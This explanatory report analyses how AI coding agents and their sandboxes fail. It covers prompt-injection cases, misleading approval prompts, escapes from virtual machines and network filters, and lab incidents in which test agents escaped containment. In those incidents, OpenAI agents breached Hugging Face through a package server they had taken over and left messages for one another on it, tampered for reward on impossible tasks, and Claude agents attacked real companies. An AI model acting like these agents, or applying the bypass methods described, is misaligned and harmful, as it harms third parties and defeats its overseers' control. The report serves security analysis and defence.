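The assistant could run shell commands that passed a filter. Its developers had built an allowlist from commands that the assistant often used in benchmark tests, leaving out those they thought dangerous. The filter also rejected certain options and blocked commands from redirecting their output. Although it used proper parsing libraries, it compared commands with fixed patterns of text, and it skipped the denylist once a command matched the allowlist. An attacker could therefore attach a forbidden command to a permitted one, whereas a cautious filter would block the whole command if any part was forbidden. Some of the permitted programs also had little-known features for starting other programs. The benchmark had shown that these programs were useful, but not what else they could do.

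Both kinds of attacker could use these gaps to run code on the hosting platform. The assistant's container did little to limit the damage. From inside it, the testers connected to an outside server and could reach internal storage with copies of repositories belonging to the assistant's subscribers. A malicious issue in one repository could therefore expose the code in another.

The other product let customers build and publish their own chatbots. The attacker in this test was a customer with a legitimate account. The testers checked whether the building tools gave such a customer access to the underlying platform, and did not count the ability to build a malicious chatbot as a flaw. A Python interpreter and a feature for writing custom tools both gave this access. When the testers asked for code that would give them remote control of the container, the model flagged the code as potentially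 unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. The custom-tool feature had a debugging screen that ran a customer's code without involving the model, so safety training could not have prevented an attack through that screen.

The interpreter's container had no restrictions on outgoing connections and few on requests to the operating system. It held security certificates and the addresses of internal services. Data also remained in its storage between sessions, so one customer might have been able to read another's.

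The researchers later asked the developers what protections they had relied on. The GitHub assistant's team said a user who tags an issue is consenting to "any and all actions performed by the agent". The chatbot platform had few restrictions because its developers expected customers to add safeguards before deploying a chatbot. The developers also trusted a cloud infrastructure that had hosted ordinary applications without trouble. Its monitoring missed the attacks because the activity came from a trusted internal service rather than an outside address.

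Eykholt and colleagues conclude that proprietary agents have similar weaknesses to open-source ones. Two unnamed products show that formal review does not reliably prevent such weaknesses, but they are too few to establish how common the weaknesses are.

To find out whether agents had improved since, the researchers studied the February 2026 code of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people control through messaging apps. It had many more defences than the products they had tested. Allowlists control who can talk to it and which tools it can use, tools can run in containers, and an automated audit checks for unsafe settings. But the rules exist at four levels (global, agent, session and tool), and the order of precedence is complicated, so users can write a valid policy that doesn't do what they intended. The audit cannot detect this because it has no record of their intentions.

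OpenClaw's main session also runs outside the sandbox by default, usually with all its user's permissions. In theory, a prompt injection could make the assistant rewrite its own settings and turn off its protections. The researchers call this an intrinsic result of an agent's power to act as its user. That seems too pessimistic, since the developers could change this default, although the assistant could then do less.

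The comparison is weak evidence of a trend in either direction. OpenClaw is a different kind of product from the two tested in 2025, and the researchers analysed its design, whereas they attacked the other two. They chose it because companies often copy or adapt open-source agents like it. The comparison does suggest that developers now know about these risks and have built defences against many of them, and that these defences have become complicated enough to cause mistakes of their own.

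### Approving one action and getting another

Kiro, a code editor from Amazon Web Services, keeps a file that lists the tool servers to start and the command for starting each one. Anything that can write to this file can choose a program for Kiro to run. Fishbein (2026), in *When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary*, showed that Kiro's agent could write to it without asking the user. In her demonstration, a user asks Kiro to fetch a web page and follow its instructions, and approves the fetch. The page also contains instructions that a human reader can't see. Kiro follows them and adds a server to the file, then reloads the file and starts the attacker's program. The attack worked within one or two attempts.

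The user had approved only the fetch. Kiro sometimes displayed a second prompt asking the user to approve the changed settings, but reloaded them whatever the user answered. A prompt like this may be worse than none, because a user who clicks "no" will believe the attack has failed. AWS told the researchers in April 2026 that it had deployed a fix, and Fishbein confirmed that version 0.11.130 was no longer vulnerable.

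AWS did not issue a CVE for Fishbein's finding, but AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) describes a very similar flaw. Before version 0.11, Kiro's file-writing tool didn't sufficiently restrict access to files that can cause programs to run, so crafted instructions could make it execute commands. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists its severity as 8.8. The AWS bulletin credits a different company, Cymulate, and gives a different file as its example. The two findings may have the same cause and fix, but AWS has not linked them.

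Kiro had an earlier version of this problem. The security blog Embrace The Red reported on the day of Kiro's release in July 2025 that the agent could reconfigure itself to run arbitrary code. AWS fixed that version within about three weeks, according to the blog's *AWS Kiro*. The blog had recommended that Kiro write no files to disk without the developer's approval. That rule would have interrupted the 2026 attack too, but developers would have seen many more prompts.

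The code that receives the user's answer to an approval prompt can also fail. The command-line version of Kiro did not check where the input to its approval prompt came from, so specially written content from another program could run tools that no user had approved. AWS's *CVE-2026-9255* (2026) lists version 1.28.0 as the fix. In Claude Code, a user can attach a comment when answering a prompt. Until version 2.1.235, a key combination that should have closed the comment box on a file prompt instead approved the action for the rest of the session and discarded the comment.

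In other cases the approval prompt is misleading. Wiz's *GhostApproval* tested six coding agents with a repository that contained a symbolic link. The link looked like a project settings file but led to a sensitive file elsewhere on the computer, such as the one that controls who can log in remotely. The repository's instructions told the agent to edit the "settings file", and all six agents followed the link.

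| Agent | What happened at the approval step | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Showed the link's name, then wrote to the sensitive file | Fixed in 3.0 (CVE-2026-50549) |
| Google Antigravity | Showed the link's name, then wrote to the sensitive file | Fixed in May 2026 |
| Claude Code | Showed the link's name, then wrote to the sensitive file | Report rejected, but recent versions show a warning |
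| Amazon Q Developer | Wrote to the file, then offered to undo the change | Fixed in language server 1.69.0 (CVE-2026-12958) |
| Windsurf | Wrote to the file, then offered to accept or reject the change | Acknowledged, no fix announced |
| Augment | Wrote to the file without asking | Acknowledged, no fix announced |

A misleading prompt was the problem in only three of the agents, although Wiz presents all the cases as one pattern. Windsurf and Amazon Q Developer would have been unsafe even with accurate prompts, because an attacker could use the changed file before the user clicks "undo". Wiz recommends that agents find a link's real destination before displaying a prompt, warn the user if it is outside the project, and write nothing until the user has agreed.

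Several of the models detected the danger. Claude Code's written reasoning identified the supposed settings file as a link, but the code for the approval prompt displayed only the link's name. The prompt could have shown the user the information they needed without any improvement to the model.

### Does approval make the user responsible?

Anthropic told Wiz that the attack was outside its threat model because the user had confirmed that they trusted the folder and then approved the edit. Anthropic later said it had added a warning about links in version 2.1.32, nine days before Wiz submitted its report. This is hard to reconcile with Wiz's account, which lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected. Wiz says versions from 2.1.173 onwards warn users before a write to a sensitive file.

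Anthropic's position has some merit. Programmers who trust a repository usually run its scripts, which can do anything the programmers can, so a hostile repository may not need a misleading link. A coding agent can't guarantee that every file its user downloads is safe. If a prompt accurately describes a dangerous command and the user clicks "yes", it is reasonable to call that a human decision.

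The prompt in Wiz's test named one file, but the edit changed another. Wiz argues that a user who is shown the wrong file can't meaningfully consent to the change. Trusting the folder didn't amount to consent either, because the changed file was outside it. A careful user could have found the link by inspecting the repository, but the prompt is meant to spare people from doing that for every edit. The vendor could solve the problem for everyone by showing the real destination. AWS, Cursor and Google all treated the behaviour as a vulnerability, and each fixed it in about three months.

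The GitHub assistant's developers made a much broader claim, that applying one tag amounts to consent to everything the agent does. But the owner who applied the tag could not see the hidden instructions, and even an owner who had seen them could not have consented for the other subscribers whose code was in the same storage. Approval in Kiro could not have transferred responsibility, because the program ignored the answer.

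Claude Code's prompt for long commands is harder to judge. It included an accurate warning that Claude Code had not checked every part of the command, so users who clicked "yes" accepted some risk. But users who had written a deny rule had already decided to block a program, and they had no reason to expect that Claude Code would ask them again because a command was longer.

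## How do sandboxes for AI agents fail?

A sandbox's limits apply whatever a command does, so unlike a policy engine, it doesn't have to predict the command's effects. It still caps the damage if the engine wrongly allows a harmful command or a tired user approves one. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, people approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them. After Anthropic added a sandbox in which most commands could run without approval, the number of prompts fell by 84%.

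This arrangement relies heavily on the sandbox, which can fail in three ways. Code can break through the isolation, data can leak through the network filter, or a program outside the sandbox can act on something the agent wrote, even though the isolation holds. Fixing one of these problems usually doesn't help with the others, though headline writers tend to call all three "sandbox escapes".

### What a sandbox shares with the computer around it

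The host is the computer that a sandbox protects. Every useful sandbox shares something with its host, because an agent with no access to the host could not edit a user's files.

| Layer | What it separates | What it still shares |
|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions, such as Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux | Files and network connections that the rules put out of reach | The host's kernel, and every file and background service that the rules leave open |
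| Container | Its own view of files and running programs | The host's kernel, and any folders the operator connects |
| Virtual machine | Its own kernel, file system and list of running programs | The hardware, the software that divides it up, and any folders the operator connects |
| Network filter | Destinations that the policy does not permit | Everything that the permitted destinations can do |

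The kernel is the core of an operating system, which handles every program's requests to open a file or a connection. Code under process restrictions, or in an ordinary container, sends those requests to the host's own kernel, so one kernel bug may be enough to let it out. Anthropic runs the code that Claude writes in its chat service in gVisor, a kind of container that reduces this risk by handling most requests in a separate program. A virtual machine has a whole kernel to itself. An attacker who takes over that kernel is still inside the machine and has to find another way out. (A micro virtual machine is a stripped-down version that starts quickly.)

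Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, points out that a micro virtual machine can isolate code from the host and other customers but still let it send out secrets or attack other systems on the internet. In an Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup work but included a request to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. The model's defences had no suspicious document to catch, because the employee had supplied the instruction personally. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic would have stopped the credentials from leaving.

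Strong isolation is also inconvenient, as Anthropic found with Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. In the first version, the whole agent, including its harness, ran inside a virtual machine, and no process outside could authorize an exception. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working, so Anthropic moved the harness to the host and kept only code execution inside. It also moved local tool servers to the host, where some of them had to run because they worked with databases there. The company says that moving the harness had minimal impact on security because the virtual machine still restricts the code that Claude runs. That seems right for the code, but a bug in the harness can now do damage on the user's own computer.

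### When the isolation breaks

Cowork users connect a folder for the agent to work in. Anthropic writes that the original design gave the virtual machine access to this folder and Claude's settings folder, and that "nothing else on the host is visible".

In July 2026 researchers at Accomplish AI showed that Claude Cowork could escape its virtual machine on a Mac. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*, the virtual machine had a writable connection to the Mac's entire file system, which Anthropic had reserved for the virtual machine's administrator account. A flaw in the Linux kernel, CVE-2026-46331, let an ordinary user inside the virtual machine become its administrator. The agent could then read and write whatever the Mac's logged-in user could, including login keys and cloud credentials. The researchers say this happened after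 they connected one folder to a new session and sent a short message, with no permission prompts. They estimated that about 500,000 people running Cowork locally on Macs had been exposed.

Anthropic had planned for an agent that gained administrator rights inside the virtual machine. In its article, Anthropic lists six isolation mechanisms and says that two of them operate outside the inner kernel and would survive such a takeover. The limit on the agent's file access was evidently not one of those two, at least in the version Accomplish AI tested.

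The kernel flaw is a software defect, though in Linux and not in Anthropic's code. Connecting the virtual machine to the whole disk was a boundary error, and it did more to make the attack serious. If the virtual machine had shared only the connected folder, an attacker with full control of the kernel would have gained little. Accomplish AI recommended that change, saying that an attacker would then have "nothing to land on". Linux developers had already fixed the kernel flaw in mid-June, according to TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot*, which gives its severity as 7.8. Updating the kernel should stop this attack, but the next kernel flaw of the same type would make it possible again.

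Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and issued no direct fix. The next version of Cowork ran in the cloud by default, and Anthropic now offers local execution only for existing desktop deployments. Running in the cloud protects the Mac's files, but it stores sessions and their files in the user's Claude account. People who still run Cowork locally remain exposed unless they harden the settings themselves. That is a lot to ask of Cowork's intended users, who can't be expected to judge a shell command, according to Anthropic's own article.

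Anthropic had a stronger case when it disputed an earlier report about the Windows version. SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) describes a chain of flaws that let the security company Armadin run commands as administrator inside Cowork's sandbox, and another flaw that removed the sandbox's network restrictions. Anthropic replied within four days that the attack did not qualify as a security issue, because the attacker must already be able to run code on the host. An attacker who can do that already has access to most of what the sandbox protects. Anthropic's argument is weaker for the network restrictions, since a user might reasonably expect them to hold, but the attacker could usually send the data directly from the host anyway.

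#### Control servers and off switches

The software that manages a sandbox needs a channel for sending commands into it, and an attacker who can reach that channel does not have to defeat the isolation. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, reportedly had a launcher that exposed a control server without authentication (CVE-2026-112346, severity 9.8). Version 1.52.0 fixes the flaw.

Two similar flaws show how much access such a server can give an attacker. In AutoAgent, a framework from a research group at the University of Hong Kong, a command server accepted connections on every network interface and ran whatever it received inside the container with administrator rights. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-86124* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 and notes that an attacker could also access the host folders connected to that container. The coding agent OpenCode started a server that let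 any program on the computer run commands with the user's permissions. Websites could use it too, because its rules for browser requests were too permissive. OSV's *CVE-2026-22812* (2026) rates this flaw at 8.8 and lists version 1.0.216 as the fix.

None of these attacks needs a language model. The flaws they exploit resemble the missing login check in AutoGen Studio, which was a software defect because its designers had intended to include one. The developers of OpenHands, AutoAgent and OpenCode seem more likely to have assumed that no stranger could reach their servers than to have intended a check. If so, these flaws are boundary errors.

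An agent may also be able to turn off its own sandbox. The Hacker News' *DeepSeek Harness Flaw Let AI Agents Disable Their Own File Sandbox* (2026) reports that text supplied by an attacker could get an agent in DeepSeek's harness to do this without anyone's approval. Releases from 0.1.2-alpha.2 onwards contain a fix. The failure is partly "model behaviour", because the attack works only if the model follows the attacker's instructions. It is also a software defect if the developers meant to require approval for turning off the sandbox and made a mistake, or a boundary error if they never considered that the agent might turn it off. Either way, the sandbox failed Anderson's requirement that a guard be tamper-proof.

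### When data leaves through the network filter

Anthropic publishes the code of the sandbox it uses for Claude Code. According to CIRCL's *GHSA-9GQJ-5W7C-VX47* (2025), an early version did not properly enforce the network restriction when an administrator's policy permitted no internet domains. An empty allowlist should be the strictest setting, but here it could let code connect to places the administrator had meant to block. Version 0.0.16 corrected the logic. Unlike in the cases that follow, nobody disputed that this was a bug.

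#### Name lookups

Before a program can connect to a website, it has to look up the site's numerical address. If no nearby server has the address stored, the request goes to a server that the domain's owner controls. The owner then sees the requested name, which can contain almost any text. A program that is allowed to look up any name can therefore send out data inside the names, even if a filter blocks all its other traffic.

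Docker Sandboxes, a product for running agents in isolation, applied its allowlist only to web traffic. Its name server passed every lookup to the host without checking the policy. Docker issued an identifier for the flaw, and OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) rates its severity at 5.7. The code interpreter in AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents, also allowed unrestricted name lookups from its sandbox. AWS said this was intended.

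Both cases are boundary errors, because the filters worked as coded but left a channel open. AWS's answer rules out only a software defect. A sandbox that connects to a short list of permitted sites needs to look up only those names, and customers who choose a restricted network because they worry about leaks are the least likely to want an exception for other lookups. One could still defend AWS's answer on the grounds that much ordinary software depends on lookups and that customers who know about the gap can add other controls. Docker's decision to publish an identifier served customers better, if only because it told them that the gap existed.

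#### The approved server that passes data on

The cloud company Vercel sells a sandbox based on micro virtual machines. By default, code inside it can connect to the whole internet, but customers can restrict connections with an allowlist. When a program opens an encrypted connection, it sends the name of the server it is connecting to, and a filter checks this name against the allowlist before any data goes through. Vercel told customers that code behind such a filter "cannot exfiltrate data", and Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* calls the filter a critical tool for preventing exfiltration.

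In October 2026 AIR, a security start-up, published a way around the sandbox's allowlist filter. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, outlines the demonstration. Code in the sandbox sends a specially made digital certificate to a server on the allowlist. While handling the certificate, that server sends the attacker's server a request that carries the stolen information. The filter doesn't block this because the sandbox never contacts the attacker's server itself.

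AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman told Smalley that Vercel had asked for time because it did not yet know how to patch the flaw. Vercel did not immediately comment. AIR had found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw, but could not rule it out. Hoffman called the leak very hard to patch. This is probably true because the leak is a boundary error. The filter correctly checks where a connection goes, but the leak depends on what an approved server does afterwards, and Vercel does not run most of the servers its customers approve.

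Two months earlier, Vercel (2026) had offered researchers up to $1 million in total for escaping its sandbox within two weeks. The highest single payment, $50,000, was for a flaw that let an attacker read or change another customer's data. That priority is sensible because Vercel's customers share its hardware. But AIR's technique doesn't cross the boundary between customers, so a contest that rewards breaking isolation gives people little reason to look for it.

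Anthropic had a simpler version of the problem in Cowork, and could fix it. Cowork's allowlist has to include Anthropic's own servers for the product to work. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could carry hidden instructions and an attacker's Anthropic account key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder, and uploaded them to the attacker's account. The filter allowed the upload because it went to an approved address. Anthropic writes in its article that "the sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated", and later that its custom proxy "was the piece that failed". Both statements can be true because the code had no defect but the rule it enforced was wrong.

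The article concludes that allowing an agent to reach a domain gives it access to every function there, which in this case included uploading files to anyone's account. Anthropic added a second proxy inside the virtual machine that passes only requests carrying the session's own credentials. This works because Anthropic issues the credentials and knows which ones belong to the session. The proxy had to be inside the machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's request. Vercel has no comparable credential to check when a customer approves a third party's server.

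### When a program outside acts on what the agent wrote

A coding agent usually works in the same folder that the programmer has open in an editor. The sandbox lets the agent write there and protects the rest of the computer. But the editor and its extensions run outside the sandbox, and they read some of the files in that folder to determine which programs to start.

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) presents seven findings of this general kind from the security company Pillar, covering Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity, another of Google's coding agents. An attacker would typically start with a prompt injection, for example in a project's documentation, that leads the agent to write the file. Pillar sells a product that tracks which files an agent wrote and records when another program runs them, so the company has a commercial interest in making the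 problem look large. The findings are solid, though, since the vendors fixed five of them and Google accepted the other two as valid.

| Product | What went wrong | Label | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antigravity | The macOS sandbox used a denylist, which left open system features that could run code outside it | Boundary error | Google downgraded the severity |
| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | The agent could reach Docker, a background service with wide access to the host | Boundary error | Fixed |
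| Cursor | The agent changed a project's copy of the Python interpreter, and an extension outside the sandbox ran it | Boundary error | Fixed |
| Cursor | Rules protecting the data folder of Git, a version-control program, missed it under another name, and Cursor's Git extension then ran a program | Software defect | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Codex | An allowlist approved a Git command by its name and ignored options that made it dangerous | Boundary error | Fixed in 0.95.0, and OpenAI paid a bounty for high severity |
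| Cursor | Cursor ran commands from a settings file that the agent could write | Boundary error | Fixed in 3.0.0 (CVE-2026-48124) |
| Antigravity | The editor ran a task file that the agent had written, despite the product's "Secure Mode" | Boundary error | Google downgraded the severity |

The labels are a matter of judgement. Cursor's Git finding counts as a software defect because the developers had tried to protect that folder and the rule failed to recognise it, much as a capital letter was enough to bypass Cursor's list of protected files. In the other six cases, the software seems to have enforced the restrictions its designers intended.

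Pillar groups the findings into four failure modes. The first is denylists, which missed dangerous features here as they did in Semantic Kernel. Pillar recommends denying everything by default instead. The second is configuration that is really code, which covers Cursor's settings file, the Python interpreter, the Git data and the Antigravity task file. The third is lists of "safe" commands that check only a command's name, a mistake that IBM's testers also found in the GitHub assistant. The fourth is privileged background services. If a sandbox stops an agent from writing to the disk directly but lets it write through Docker, the agent can still make any write that Docker allows.

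Only the four configuration findings closely fit Pillar's summary, in which the agent writes something that a trusted program outside the sandbox later uses. The denylist finding is close to an ordinary break in the isolation, and the Codex finding belongs with the permission rules discussed in the previous section. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* applies the summary to all seven findings, which makes them sound more alike than they are.

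#### Google's downgrade

Google classed the two Antigravity findings as "other valid security vulnerabilities" and lowered their severity because it considered them difficult to exploit. An attacker would need to deceive the user, or the user would have to trust a repository containing a prompt injection. According to The Next Web, which cites Neowin, Google patched neither.

Google's reasoning has some force, as Anthropic's reply to Wiz did, because programmers tend to run the code of a repository they trust. However, prompt injections can also come from a document, a bug report or a software component in an honest repository. Programmers presumably switch on Secure Mode because a project might contain hostile text, so the presence of such text is a poor reason to discount a bypass. Google was also inconsistent, since it fixed the symbolic-link flaw in Antigravity in May 2026 even though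 that attack also needed a hostile repository.

Patches for individual files have not ended the problem. *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (The Hacker News, September 2026) reported eight flaws in how seven agents handled Git's settings, four of them unpatched at publication. The dangerous settings came with the repository, so the agent did not have to write anything. Claude Code had a related weakness until early 2026. At startup, it read a project's settings, which could name commands to run, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed this by having Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading such files. The fix protects against any file in the folder, including ones nobody has thought of yet, but only until the user says yes and the agent begins to write.

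As more general fixes, Pillar recommends running the editor's extensions under the same limits as the agent and requiring approval whenever the agent changes a file that can start a program. Both have drawbacks, since extensions often need access that an agent should not have, and someone still has to list the files that can start programs.

### Is "sandbox escape" the right name?

To the user, it hardly matters how the agent's influence got out. Someone who turns on a sandbox expects the rest of the computer to be safe, and in Pillar's demonstrations it was not. The idea of a trusted computing base supports this view. If a sandbox is meant to guarantee that nothing an agent produces will run outside it without consent, then the trusted base includes the Python extension, the Git extension and Docker, whether or not the sandbox's designers thought of them. Cohen and colleagues even write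 that an agent able to write other systems' future inputs "was never sandboxed in the first place".

When an agent writes something that another system later uses as input, this should count as a sandbox failure only if a program runs the agent's work automatically, before anyone has decided to run it. For example, an editor searching for Python installations might start an interpreter that the agent has changed. A programmer running the finished test suite should not count, because coding agents are meant to produce inputs for other systems and the programmer expects to run the result. If all such cases counted as failures, it would be impossible to sandbox a useful coding agent.

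The stronger objection to calling every failure an escape is that the word suggests tighter isolation as the remedy, which would not have fixed the cases here. Putting Cursor's agent in a virtual machine would not have prevented the interpreter attack if the editor on the host still opened the same folder. It would not have helped with AIR's certificate either, since Vercel's sandbox already runs in a micro virtual machine. Even the Cowork attack on the Mac, which comes closest to an escape, left the virtual machine's outer boundary intact and went through a connection that Anthropic had built into it. Anthropic says that in its products generally, the widely used isolation software has been dependable and the weak parts have been the ones it wrote itself.

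It would be clearer to use "escape" only for code that gets out of its isolation, and to describe a filter leak or misplaced trust in the agent's files as such. Vendors might object to this narrower usage, or welcome it, because it could make their products sound safer than they are. As AWS and Google both showed, a vendor can use a narrow reading of a flaw to justify leaving it in place. But a vendor can also agree that its sandbox worked as designed and still move the boundary, as Anthropic did when it added the second proxy to Cowork.

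## Why did laboratory test environments fail to contain AI agents in 2026?

Before releasing a model, AI companies test how well it can break into computers. They run these tests without the filters that stop customers from using the model for attacks, because the filters would hide what the model can do. The sandbox therefore has to contain an agent that has been told to attack something and has fewer safeguards than the finished product. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all learned that agents in such tests had attacked real organisations.

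In the most serious case, OpenAI's agents got out of a test called ExploitGym in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report in August that traces the agents' path through its systems.

### What OpenAI wanted the environment to block

In ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a specified vulnerability and has to develop a working attack on it. The agent proves that the attack works by retrieving a piece of secret data called a flag. Each agent ran in its own container, and network rules blocked direct connections to the internet.

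The agents still had to install software, so OpenAI gave them a package server, which keeps copies of software packages and fetches others from public sources on request. The server ran Artifactory, a JFrog product. Agents could not connect directly to the internet, but they could connect to this server, which had internet access. According to OpenAI, this reduced direct outside access and made installations more reliable. Some workloads could also read web pages through a separate, centrally controlled cache.

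Keeping agents from roaming the internet therefore depended on the package server as well as the containers and the network rules. The server ran Artifactory, which JFrog built to distribute software. Artifactory is not explicitly designed to keep its users' activities apart, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an inquiry by staff of the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI weakened the separation further by giving many of its containers the same login credential for the server.

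### From a stray file to an outage

On May 8 an agent in a training run was given a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it required online files the agent could not reach. The agent tried and failed to make the package server fetch the files, but the attempt left a file on the server. Four days later an agent with a similar problem deliberately left a note there asking for a file it was missing. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own, and the server gradually became a message board. The agents did not need to exploit a vulnerability to do this, because the shared credential let them write to the server.

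By May 26, agents had found a flaw that made the package server pass their requests on to outside websites. Around then, an internal team noticed the message board and some of the forbidden internet access. OpenAI now says some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

On June 26 agents in an ExploitGym run took over the package server. An old function for renewing login credentials had a previously unknown flaw that made it return a valid administrator credential in exchange for a forged one. The agents created their own accounts and installed plugins that let them run commands on the server. A day later a monitoring tool detected a scan of the research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the package server as a message board and a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

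The agents used the server so heavily that it stopped working late on July 4. While restoring it, responders found an unauthorised account and the plugins. They took the server offline, and over the next day OpenAI rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the functions the agents had exploited. It also reported the credential flaw to JFrog. The cyber tests resumed on July 7. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that a message board existed or why it mattered.

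### Through the rebuilt server to Hugging Face

The repair held for about two days. Early on July 8, agents reached a public website through the rebuilt server, and they later exploited another previously unknown flaw in the server. They also built a new message board, this time using folder names. Wijk and colleagues explain that the agents no longer needed the shared credential because the permissions required to install packages were enough. The main model in the incident was an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained during the weeks when the first message board and the first route to the internet were open.

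On July 9, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. One tried to connect to the internet from there, but OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection. The agent then got out by exploiting the package server, which the controls were set to allow connections to.

Once online, agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to their tests. On July 10, one of them found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Over the next three days, agents combined credentials like these with flaws in the software that Hugging Face uses to process datasets. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained the equivalent of administrator access to one cluster of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used customers' accounts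 on two other services to store files and relay traffic.

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13. The company counted about 17,600 actions in its report, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

### How OpenAI connected the two incidents

Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16 and reported it to the local police before it knew whose agents were responsible (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attacker had reached its data.

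Meanwhile, agents were still active inside OpenAI. On July 19 they used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel, CVE-2026-53362, to break out of one of the package server's containers and take control of the machine it ran on. In a separate run, agents found a signing key that earlier agents had stolen and left in a part of the server's storage that anyone could read. They used the key to create new administrator credentials for themselves. From there, agents moved into OpenAI's cloud systems, where they read 956 stored secrets.

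This activity set off an alert, and responders stopped the ExploitGym runs. Early on July 20, they removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created in OpenAI's systems. They also found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored with another company. When they warned Hugging Face, it said it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in to its systems. OpenAI thus traced the attack to its own agents a week after Hugging Face had ended it and four days after the public announcement.

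### Which failures were necessary?

Several of the most striking failures at OpenAI were not necessary for the breach of Hugging Face. It would still have happened if any one of them had been avoided.

| Failure | Label | Did the Hugging Face breach depend on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxed agents could contact a package server that had access to the internet | Boundary error | Yes |
| The rebuilt package server had a previously unknown flaw that let agents out | Software defect | Yes |
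| The agents attacked systems outside their assigned task | Model behaviour | Yes |
| Hugging Face's dataset software had flaws | Software defect | Yes, for running code on its servers |
| On-call staff let the run continue after the June 27 alert | Human decision | Possibly |
| Many containers shared one credential | Boundary error | Only indirectly, since OpenAI had removed it from new workloads |
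| The package server gave agents an administrator credential in June | Software defect | Only indirectly, since OpenAI had blocked the function |
| The Linux kernel had a publicly known flaw | Software defect | No, since agents used it only on July 19, inside OpenAI |

Stopping the run on June 27 would probably have prevented the breach only if it had led to a more thorough investigation than the one OpenAI carried out in July. The responders in June had fairly accurate information. They knew that agents were using the server as a message board and a route through the network. On July 5 OpenAI did much of what its staff had declined to do in June. It took the server offline, investigated, and repaired what it found, but agents were out again within days of the restart.

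The restart on July 7 seems to have mattered more. OpenAI had just learned that its agents could find new flaws in the package server, and it let them use the same product again. Patching could not have made this safe, because nobody knew what other flaws it had. According to noze's *OpenAI and Hugging Face at Black Hat 2026*, JFrog later fixed nine vulnerabilities in Artifactory, and official records credit eight of them to OpenAI's researchers. Calling the restart a "human decision" is imperfect, since the leaders lacked an accurate picture of the message board.

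The shared credential made the first message board possible, and agents used it in June to obtain administrator rights. OpenAI believes that training then reinforced these habits. In training, agents sometimes received a reward for finishing a task by tampering with the software around it, and the rate of tampering rose over at least one of the runs that produced the research model. Removing the credential in July could not undo what the model had already learned.

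Another cause, which the table omits because it was not part of the safety system, is that many ExploitGym tasks seem to be impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task. ExploitGym's creators had said that some tasks might be impossible, so OpenAI could have removed the suspicious ones or told agents that they could give up. That would have removed much of the reason to probe the package server, but it would not have fixed the server's weaknesses.

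### An open connection in tests by Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. All six used test environments from Irregular, a company that builds cybersecurity tests for AI developers. Claude's prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online and neither company had noticed.

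These agents reached the internet through a boundary error. The network configuration allowed the connection, so they didn't have to break out of a sandbox. Anthropic attributes the connection to a misconfiguration and to a "misunderstanding" between the two companies. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that the internet access was unintentional, but adds that realistic tests sometimes need controlled access. Perhaps the companies had different ideas about whether these tests should be online. Neither account identifies the setting that was wrong.

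The six runs fall into three incidents:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the fictional company it was supposed to attack. It found a real company whose website had the same name and broke into that instead, gaining access to a database with several hundred rows of production data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public Python index. It stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude then used to get further into the company's systems.
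- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the company was real.

Irregular traces the fault to a single test scenario, but Anthropic writes that each incident involved a different scenario. If Anthropic is right, the fault was probably in something that several tests shared. The fault also went undetected for a long time. In September 2026, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed because it overlooked some of the runs with internet access.

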